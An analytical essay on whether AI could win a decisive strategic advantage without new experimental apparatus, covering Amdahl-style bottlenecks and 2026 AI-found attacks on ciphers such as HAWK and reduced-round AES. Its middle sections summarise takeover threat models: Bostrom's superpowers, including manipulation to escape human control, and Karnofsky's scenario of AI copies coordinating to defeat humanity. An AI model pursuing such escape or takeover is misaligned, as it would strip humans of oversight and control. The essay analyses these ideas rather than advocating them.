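# Could a decisive advantage be won without new scientific instruments?

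## The argument, and the limits on thinking faster

In writing about artificial intelligence, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it could take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase into use in 2014 to discuss machines far more intelligent than people, and the idea now underlies much of the debate over whether states should race each other to advanced AI. A common objection is that new weapons, drugs and materials come from experiments, and experiments need equipment. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a physicist may spend most of its time waiting for someone to build that equipment.

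Progress in some fields appears not to depend on waiting for experiments. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and for the most part neither do programmers, hackers, military planners or people who persuade others for a living. An actor with far better AI than its rivals might therefore pull ahead in these fields first. It is harder to say whether it could win a decisive strategic advantage in them without any new scientific instruments.

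### Why physical science waits

Physicists wait for apparatus because several theories can fit everything already known, and only a new measurement will show which is right. In 1964 Peter Higgs and a few others proposed a field that gives elementary particles their mass, along with a particle that experimenters could look for. The theory did not predict the particle's mass, so physicists could not work out where to look by calculation alone. Searches with earlier machines found nothing conclusive. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, and two teams there announced the particle's discovery in July 2012, forty-eight years after the proposal. Research of this kind is apparatus-paced, meaning that its speed depends much more on how fast people can build instruments and run experiments than on how fast anyone thinks.

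In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), who works at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, supposes that machines already do nearly all the computer-based part of science better and more cheaply than people, and asks what would then slow science down. He answers that accelerators have limited beam time and telescopes have limited nights. Technicians must prepare specimens, a safety committee may have to meet, and some observations cannot be made later if they are missed.

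His counter-example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest number of points a network can have when no point has more than a given number of links and no two points lie more than a given number of steps apart. Enthusiasts keep a table of the best known answers for 126 combinations of these two limits. Its log shows 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the combinations. DeBardeleben warns that the older entries are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the burst. Still, such a field can move quickly because each proposed network is a trial, meaning a test of an idea against something that can show it wrong, and the trial takes next to no time or money. A program counts the links and steps, then accepts or rejects the network.

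### The arithmetic of the limit

How much the waiting matters is a piece of school arithmetic. Let a project take one unit of time, and let thinking fill a share p of it. Everything else (building, measuring, waiting for cells to grow) fills the remaining 1 − p. If thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the thinking now takes p/s, and the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

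Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967. The AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain it with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

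In the formula the ride plays the part of thinking, so p = 2/3. With s at 1,000 the gain is 2.99. As s grows without end, p/s shrinks to nothing, the denominator settles at 1/3, and the gain never passes 3. Other shares give very different ceilings:

| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
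| Two-thirds | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | none |

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy suggests that AI could speed up 90% of the work in pure mathematics but 30% in commercial aviation, where people still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and retrain pilots. He presents these figures as guesses, but their exact values matter a great deal. Raising a field's share from 90% to 99% makes its maximum overall speedup ten times larger, even though most people would describe the field in much the same way.

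*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a tenfold ceiling for biology from the opposite assumption. In its account, AI speeds up the routine 90% of the labour, such as running assays and screening compounds, while the other 10%, insight, stays slow because ideas have to come one after another. The paper uses this to support a well-known forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. (A tenfold speedup gives the ten years. Five would require a fast share of 95%.) So the formula shows how much a slow part limits the overall speedup, but identifying that part requires knowledge of the field.

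It also assumes that the slow part stays as slow as before, which is probably too pessimistic. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on laboratory work and estimated that cognitive tasks could eventually become up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster. In the shopping example, dividing the thinking time by 100 and the waiting time by 25 gives a speed-up of 50, compared with the earlier ceiling of 3.

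That is optimistic. In one protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe, automation cut a job of six to twelve months to six months, including shipping delays. Its designers' best case of one or two weeks assumes that the equipment runs continuously. The team interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments, though they thought it could well do so for writing papers.

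### Thought in place of experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is a ceiling and deny that it is low. A good enough thinker, in their view, does not leave the waiting alone:

- Old observations may already contain the answer, so that no new test is necessary. They point to robots whose control software learned in simulation.
- A faster test may be just as reliable, or a great many quick, poor tests run side by side may add up to one good one.
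- Several tests can go into a single run, if untangling the data afterwards is cheap for a mind that thinks very fast.
- New equipment can run the experiments faster. Their example is a bacterium engineered to make every drug on a list, so that the laboratory fills one order instead of many.
- A designer can take the ten best guesses, build a device that works whichever of them is true, and skip the tests.

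Most of these methods still need a laboratory. The exceptions are finding the answer in existing data and designing for every possibility, though the second needs one when someone builds the device. The other methods let researchers learn more from each experiment.

Their evidence that people already substitute thought for experiments is a contrast between software and space probes. Changing a program is cheap and quick, so programmers try things constantly, tolerate software that half works, and fix whatever is most broken. Every experiment on a probe is expensive, so its engineers spend a long time getting the design right, pack in as many experiments as they can, and fit general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from the ground when somebody has a new idea. The contrast does show that people think more when experiments are expensive. It also shows that an experiment can involve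 a long wait that thinking cannot shorten. The Cassini probe, for example, left Earth in October 1997 and reached Saturn in July 2004.

Of the two cases, software is the one relevant to winning an advantage without new instruments. A programmer who thinks a thousand times faster can start the next trial as soon as the last one fails, at least until the programmer has to wait for the computers.

The historical examples are more mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that general relativity went eight years before anyone tested it on new data, the eclipse photographs of 1919, and that the delay blocked no real progress because the theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. That figure is right only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein had not yet finished the theory and his figure for the bending of starlight was half the correct one. He found the mistake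 by thinking, without any eclipse photographs, which supports their argument better than the example they give. However, the facts about Mercury came from generations of astronomers using telescopes, and a machine that draws answers from old data still depends on the instruments that collected it.

The same is largely true of the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year plan and $300 million under a $3 billion budget. Researchers kept finding the bottleneck and working on it, as described in the supplement. The project still took thirteen years, and better equipment helped remove the bottlenecks.

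DeBardeleben raises a similar objection to his own argument: if reasoning becomes easy, then choosing among ideas and checking them should become easy too, since both involve reasoning. He doesn't dispute this, but on his account some questions remain, including any that depend on a measurement nobody has made. The mass of the Higgs particle was such a question for decades, and it is hard to see how any of Yudkowsky and Soares's methods would have settled it without a collider.

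Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the fullest account of what intelligence cannot hurry, in an essay that is otherwise very hopeful about AI. He borrows a thought from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and in the same way one can ask what else a task needs once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five things:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and many experiments have to come in sequence, each building on the one before.
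- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might do little better, he thinks, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.
- Constraints from humans, among them the law, the rules for clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits.
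- Physical law, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to restrict progress severely at first, then ease as AI systems invent new methods or build the missing tools. He also argues that insight is often scarcer than equipment. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

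His view is therefore closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares than one might expect. Everyone here thinks that intelligence will find ways round the waits, but they disagree about how soon. The early period matters most to somebody trying to win a decisive advantage, because rivals are working too. If an AI needs ten years to get round a shortage of accelerators, its rivals also have those ten years to work.

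Amodei's list of things that move at a fixed pace includes communication with people and even the software that the world already runs on. So even persuaders and hackers, who don't need a new scientific instrument such as a particle accelerator, have to wait for other people and other people's machines.

### A lead large enough to take the world

Bostrom defined a decisive advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on the book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This standard is so high that a country could be the richest and best armed in the world, able to black out a rival's cities at will, and still fall well short of it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses an even stricter definition, which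 requires an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent.

Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a criterion that is easier to check. The holder must be able, acting alone, to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to develop. It must also plausibly be willing to do so. A plague that would kill nearly everyone might serve a terrorist group, but a democratic government would never release it, so the plague would not give that government a decisive advantage.

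Bostrom also named six abilities, his "cognitive superpowers", that would help a machine take control. An ability counts as super only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do put together. *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the reading-group notes, lists the six with their uses, and it is not hard to sort them by whether they call for a laboratory:

- Intelligence amplification, by which the machine makes itself more intelligent. This takes computers, and no laboratory.
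- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition. This takes information about the opposition and little else.
- Social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control. Here people take the place of the apparatus.
- Hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure. The hacker needs a way in.
- Technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport. This one plainly needs a laboratory, and after that a factory.
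- Economic productivity, for making money to spend on the rest. Trading shares or selling software needs no laboratory, but a good deal of the economy consists of making things.

Four of the six abilities need no laboratory, and economic productivity can partly do without one. The clear exception is the ability that produces weapons, which weakens the argument. Bostrom would answer that one ability can lead to others, so a machine that is very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks. That answer works fairly well for skills but less well for developing a new missile.

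The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in the same notes, doubts that greater intelligence would necessarily bring greater power. Bostrom reasons that a small increase in brain size made humans masters of the planet, so a large increase in intelligence should do far more. Davis replies that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared gave no species such mastery. The gap between a superintelligence and people might be like the gap between people and mice, but it might also be like the gap between elephants and mice, and elephants do not run the world.

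Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to show in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers, without superpowers. Suppose a company trains an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no better. Such a system costs far more to train than to run. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used for the training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the American armed forces with their reserves, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more of themselves on each one. He compares them to a vast, skilled population on another planet trying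 to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks that anyone who would worry about the planet should worry about the AIs.

The comparison is good, but it supports the argument less than it first seems to. Several hundred million workers can try several hundred million ideas at once, but they cannot shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before. Karnofsky's story also moves beyond the internet, where it starts. His AIs recruit human allies, buy property, set up factories, and build robots and perhaps biological weapons, so the story involves laboratory work before it ends.

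He also answers the objection that many countries and companies would have AI and would keep each other in check. He argues that if AIs everywhere are willing to work together, the outcome depends on their total strength against humans. That may be right about an AI revolt, but it doesn't show that a single state or company could win a decisive advantage over rivals whose own AI still works for them.

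Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's page, thinks such a winner would not normally emerge, because new technologies spread. A small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually makes more money by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

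A reader on the same page objected that the team could steal assets instead of earning them, or target a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that to steal successfully, the team would have to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than to let it rob them. He conceded that a very fast jump in ability, especially one that surprised the world, could change the result.

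### Four premises

The case for winning without new instruments comes down to four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Some domains offer cheap, fast trials, or need no trials at all.
2. An actor with much better AI could pull far ahead in those domains.
3. Rivals could not catch up, or patch their weaknesses, in time.
4. The lead converts into lasting control.

The last step, conversion, is going from being better at something than everyone else to holding lasting power over them. It deserves its own name because it is easy to skip.

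The first claim is in tension with the third, because whatever lets the leader go fast without instruments lets the followers do so too. DeBardeleben makes this point about his own employer, arguing that a national laboratory with a beamline has no edge when a problem needs only computers and public information, because others can assemble the models and computing power elsewhere. Rivals may not even have to do the work themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a huge lead in ability is unlikely to last as long as well-funded spies can steal a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces.

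Bostrom answers this kind of worry by arguing that progress may accelerate. If abilities are improving fast enough, a project that started only a little later can still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. Pimpale thinks this argument suited how people pictured AI around 2010, when they could imagine a program rewriting itself within hours. Systems like today's would take months or years to make the same gains, and several projects would probably be making them at the same time.

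Conversion has had too little attention. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions whether cyber attacks would be enough to establish control, and whether persuasion and propaganda could do so without any attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says a cyberweapon might destroy a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that no military advantage is decisive unless it undermines the threat of nuclear retaliation.

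Eight cases, some from 2026 and some much older, test these premises. The useful questions for each are what served as the experiment, what resources it required, how rivals could respond, and whether the gain led to power.

Work that needs no new instruments can still be held up by other things. The most obvious is computers, which cost money and can be in short supply. Someone who attacks a network or a cipher needs access to the target, or at least a good copy of it to practise on. A persuader needs human subjects, who answer at human speed and may tell each other what they have heard. Some methods also have to be kept secret because they stop working once the victim knows of them. Pimpale observes that an advantage of this kind is no good as a threat, so its owner can benefit only by using it. Plans also take time to play out, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list this among the things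 a very fast thinker would end up waiting for.

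## Mathematics: AI attacks on ciphers in 2026

Most theorems take decades to affect anything outside mathematics, if they ever do. The big exception is cryptanalysis, the study of how to read or forge messages protected by a cipher without the key. Someone who found a fast way to break a widely used cipher could read other people's secrets and pass off false messages as genuine on every machine that used it, without building anything. Allied codebreakers had this kind of access in the Second World War.

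The trials are also about as easy to run as trials get. To test an attack, a researcher generates a random key, encrypts a message with it, and checks whether the attack recovers the key. If better AI can bring power without new instruments in any field, it should do so in this one. In 2026, AI systems began to find attacks that specialists had missed.

### Ciphers, signatures and lattices

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. With a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key. The most widely used symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, which the US government adopted in 2001. With a public-key system, each person has a public key for scrambling messages and a private key for unscrambling them, so strangers can write to each other safely without first agreeing on a secret. The best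 known is RSA, which three computer scientists invented in 1977. An RSA public key contains the product of two enormous prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Anyone who could do that could work out the private key.

To sign a document digitally, the signer computes a number from the document and a private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the number matches the document. Browsers rely on signatures to tell a bank's website from an impostor's, and computers rely on them to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker who could forge signatures could install almost anything on other people's machines, which is arguably worse than reading their mail.

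Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use are secure. People trust them because many experts have tried to break them and failed. Cryptographers therefore measure a cipher's strength by the number of steps in the best known attack, usually written as a power of two. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work. A well-funded organisation can carry out 2^64 steps, but nobody can carry out 2^128. A new idea can suddenly lower the number of steps needed, which weakens the cipher for everyone who uses it.

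In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found such an idea for RSA, but it works only on a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles. No one has yet built one big enough to break RSA this way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nonetheless ran a competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning ciphers and signatures that should withstand quantum computers too. It published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices. Two computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA produces signatures.

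A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. A set of arrows, one for each dimension, describes the whole grid, because following them forwards and backwards leads to every point. The same grid can have one set of short arrows nearly at right angles, which are easy to work with, and another set of long arrows that point in almost the same direction. In many schemes, roughly speaking, the private key is a short set and the public key is a long one. Finding a short set from the long one is simple on graph paper and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in several hundred dimensions.

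Most practical schemes use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry lets a short key describe a large grid. For at least a decade, people have worried that this symmetry might also help an attacker.

### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports two attacks that the company's researchers found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The attacks exploit weaknesses in the mathematics, unlike the programming errors that the same model had earlier found in encryption software.

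The first attack was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme and a candidate in NIST's competition for further post-quantum signatures. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on how hard it is to work out how to turn one lattice so that it lies exactly on top of another. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker would benefit from finding a suitable automorphism, a way of moving a lattice so that every point lands on a lattice point, as a quarter-turn does with graph paper. They had not settled whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice, and Claude found one.

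At the smallest key size, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Anthropic's program takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). If each step took as long under the old attack, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years. The program recovered keys good enough to sign with for two HAWK-256 challenges, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

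HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to attack, since the work still grows exponentially with key size. But its designers would have to double the keys to get back the security they had claimed, and small keys were much of the scheme's appeal. NIST has since pulled HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*

Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for its models. Several copies of Claude worked together with access to published papers and mathematical software. The one researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and gave mostly managerial advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second worked it out, and both accepted it after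 exchanging messages.

The second attack concerned AES with a 128-bit key, which scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. In the best attacks on seven rounds, the attacker fills a huge table with halfway results computed from one end of the cipher, then looks for a match from the other end. At one stage of the previous best attack, from 2013, the attacker had to guess among 256 values and look up every guess. Claude devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever of the 256 values is right, so the attacker needs only one look-up instead of 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Claude found other savings to make up for that. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, depending on how one measures the running time.

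A researcher at Anthropic built software that let Claude propose and test hypotheses. The first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied to yield anything, and the researcher replied that models tend to assume a problem is impossible and need a good deal of prompting. Once the target was seven rounds, the researcher sent three more substantive prompts, which contained no mathematics and told Claude to stick to the target and stop looking for easy results. Three days later Claude had the Möbius Bridge. Within a few more days, after producing about a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), it had the attack that Anthropic published.

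Checking took much longer than discovery. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. By Amdahl's law, if discovery takes one week and checking takes four, even instant discovery would shorten the whole job by only a fifth. The HAWK attack was far easier to check, because anybody can run the program and see whether it produces a usable key. The seven-round AES attack needs so much computation that nobody can ever run it, so somebody has to check it by reading a long argument.

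Neither result affected a system in use. HAWK was still a candidate, and the AES attack covers all but three of the cipher's rounds. The AES attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing with the same key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Making the attacker's calculations 800 times faster does not shorten that time.

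Some follow-up work is closer to practice, though still on weakened ciphers. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs on a desktop computer within hours. Anthropic also helped academics build CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing models. Models tested on it found a way to recover keys from the encryption scheme SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI, according to Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026). Anthropic's researchers write that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

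The attacks on HAWK suggest that such discoveries would be hard to turn into a lasting lead. The first attack cost $100,000, which any government and a great many companies could afford. A separate team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical route. The two leading companies' models were apparently good enough to damage HAWK at about the same time, so neither company would have had the secret to itself for long.

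### A code broken by computers

In September 2026 Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number that had long been a public challenge. He relied on computing power as well as help from Claude, using up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026). The job took about ten days and produced no faster way of factoring, according to *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

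RSA keys in ordinary use have 2,048 bits. The number field sieve is the best established factoring method for ordinary computers. A standard formula for its approximate work, without the smaller terms, implies that a 2,048-bit number takes something like 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one, or about a billion years on Weis's chips. More chips, whether Weis's or any rival's, would help with the next challenge number or two, but factoring RSA-2048 on ordinary computers would take a new idea.

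### An attack that needs a machine nobody has

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main paper gives a new quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards already in use. Major browsers and the messaging services Signal and iMessage support ML-KEM.

The new algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, meaning that it is faster on large enough problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a fixed number of components, it is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, where n measures the size of each structured component in the lattice. Cryptographers had believed that the best attacks took exponential time.

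A method can win in the limit and lose everywhere that matters. The following formulas are toys, made up for illustration, and do not describe any real attack. Suppose an old method takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log2 n)^3):

| n | Old method | New method | Which is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^512 | Old |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1000 | Old |
| 8,192 | 2^2048 | 2^2197 | Old |
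| 16,384 | 2^4096 | 2^2744 | New |
| 65,536 | 2^16384 | 2^4096 | New |

At n = 1,024, log2 n is 10 and its cube is 1,000, so the new method takes 2^1000 steps, compared with 2^256 for the old one. The new method is faster only above about n = 9,100. Its advantage then grows without limit as n increases, so a mathematician would rightly call it the better algorithm. But even at n = 16,384, where it is much faster than the old method, it takes 2^2744 steps, more than any computer will ever perform. A cipher used with n = 1,024 would be as safe as before.

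The attack is also impractical against the real standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 independent cryptographers, calls its scale "galactic" in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Previously known attacks are also hopeless in practice, but they need vastly fewer operations. Strengthening the standards also makes the new attack harder, because users keep n at 256 and add more components, and the number of components appears in the exponent of the new algorithm's running time.

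Anthropic had said much of this itself, reporting that it had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat. It still considers both standards among the strongest available, but says the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

How much lower is a matter of judgement. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects someone to improve the attack before long, and says the open question is whether any improvement will reach the sizes people use. Keegan Ryan (2026) of the security firm Trail of Bits notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks on lattice schemes had made almost no use of the structure, on the assumption that it made no difference. He thinks cryptographers should now reassess the strength of the keys, and advises users of the standards to do nothing for now.

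The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein has warned about structured lattices since 2014, before Claude existed. In June, he pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that human researchers had already found a polynomial-time quantum attack on a famous earlier encryption system when it uses the same kind of structure as ML-KEM. Claude extended that kind of attack to problems much closer to the standards.

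Some of the search's results favor defenders. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but have less structure for an attacker to exploit. Some of the other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. A long, capable search that finds no better attack is evidence of security, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the searchers tried. The review group asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they put into each attempt.

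Finding the lattice result took thinking, but using it would have to wait for new apparatus, as the search for the Higgs particle did. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reported that Anthropic published machine-checked proofs along with the papers, so a program has verified the reasoning step by step. That removes part of the checking that delayed the AES result in July. But nobody can run the algorithm on a real key, or even a small practice one, without a quantum computer. Ryan told the *Wall Street Journal* that findings of this kind are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Even a much better version of the algorithm, efficient enough to threaten ML-KEM, would be unusable until physicists had built the computer.

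### The rumour about RSA

For a few days in late November, many people believed that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. The rumour seems to have grown around the real result about lattices. Talk of a codebreaking advance began around 15 November and at first concerned the ciphers behind cryptocurrencies, according to Khaama Press's *Elon Musk Raises Fears of AI Breaking RSA-2048 Encryption*. Anthropic sent its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November.

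On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had a polynomial-time method for factoring, one where the work grows fairly slowly with the number of digits. He said he did not know whether this was true and that the story might have changed in retelling. The Russian-language article *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) recounts that he later struck the comment out and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. Three days later he wrote that a breakthrough in *theoretical* cryptanalysis was coming, but that it would not endanger systems in use.

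The app developer Franz Bruckhoff posted on 26 November that an AI company was rumoured to have cracked RSA-2048, and on 29 November Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people". Germany's federal cybersecurity agency began examining the claim. Metz reported in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours. The papers, which came out on the evening of 30 November, were about lattices. No one has publicly demonstrated a break of RSA-2048.

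If the rumour had been true and the company had told nobody, it would have had a large advantage, though a narrower one than the headlines suggested. As Business Standard's *Explained* points out, the data that passes between a browser and a website is usually encrypted with AES, while RSA mostly helps to show that the website is genuine. A company that could break RSA could forge that evidence, but it would then have to get between the two parties and impersonate the site while they were communicating. It could also read stored messages from systems that used RSA to protect their keys, and sign false software updates where the manufacturer relied on RSA. These abilities would be extremely valuable for spying, but it is much less clear that they would amount to control over other states, and each forged update would give the victims a chance to notice.

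The secret might not have lasted, either. Word of the lattice papers spread well before publication. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a copy, posted a hash of the title, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that he could later prove he had seen the paper. A title cannot be computed from its hash, but a guess can be checked against it. In less than an hour, Michael Debono had posted a title with the same hash and thanked Google's Gemini model for its help. Some of the leakage came from Anthropic's decision to consult outsiders. A company planning to exploit its discovery would not have consulted them, but it would still have had to trust its own staff.

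### Claimed proofs and checked ones

Some people believed the rumour partly because AI companies had been announcing a series of famous mathematical results. Some of these results are better established than others.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it governs how the prime numbers are spread out. In its report on the encryption scare, The Straits Times mentions a "claimed proof" by a mathematician working with Claude, which remains only a claim until specialists have checked it. Anthropic had earlier reported a more modest advance by an unreleased Claude model, which raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A full proof would probably be of little help to codebreakers, because mathematicians have long designed algorithms on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and knowing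 how primes are spread out on average does not reveal which two someone multiplied together.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. Newspapers report that OpenAI solved the problem in September, without the word "claimed". Before awarding the prize, the institute requires publication, a two-year wait, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so nobody can collect it before late 2028.

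OpenAI and Anthropic also presented proofs, at almost the same time, that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture holds that some easily defined polynomials take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. Two teams reaching the same answer makes it more credible, but each proof still has to be checked separately, and for now both are claims. Neither would break a cipher. If anything, defenders would welcome a proof that something is hard to compute.

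One result is directly linked to ciphers. In a footnote, the Cryptography Incident Review Group refers to OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that a certain standard logic puzzle takes at least exponential time to solve in the worst cases. Other researchers have used the refutation to build attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, in time that grows slightly more slowly than an exponential. The group treats the refutation as established and does not suggest that the attacks threaten anything in use. Still, the attacks can be tested in practice without a quantum computer, so they may deserve more attention than they have had.

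The year's best-checked results are less famous. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and recover a key. A program has checked the proofs in the lattice papers, but that check doesn't show whether the formal statement captures what cryptographers care about, or what computing resources the algorithm would need on a real key. People still have to check the other results by reading them, which is slow. Anthropic predicted in July that human researchers would soon become the bottleneck in academic cryptography, because models would produce results faster than people could judge whether they were correct, new or useful.

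### How the defenders responded

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the scheme's weakness in June, a month before it told the public. It gave the lattice papers to cryptographers two weeks before release and shared drafts with the US government. Such disclosure is ordinary good practice in the field, and it deliberately gives up the advantage, because every rival can stop using a cipher once its weakness is public. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, criticised the company's handling of events in November, saying it had let speculation build for weeks.

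Some findings may also remain unpublished. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use. It did not name the systems. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The warning could refer to the lattice papers, since ML-KEM is in current use. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The government has not said whether its warning concerns anything beyond Anthropic's published work.

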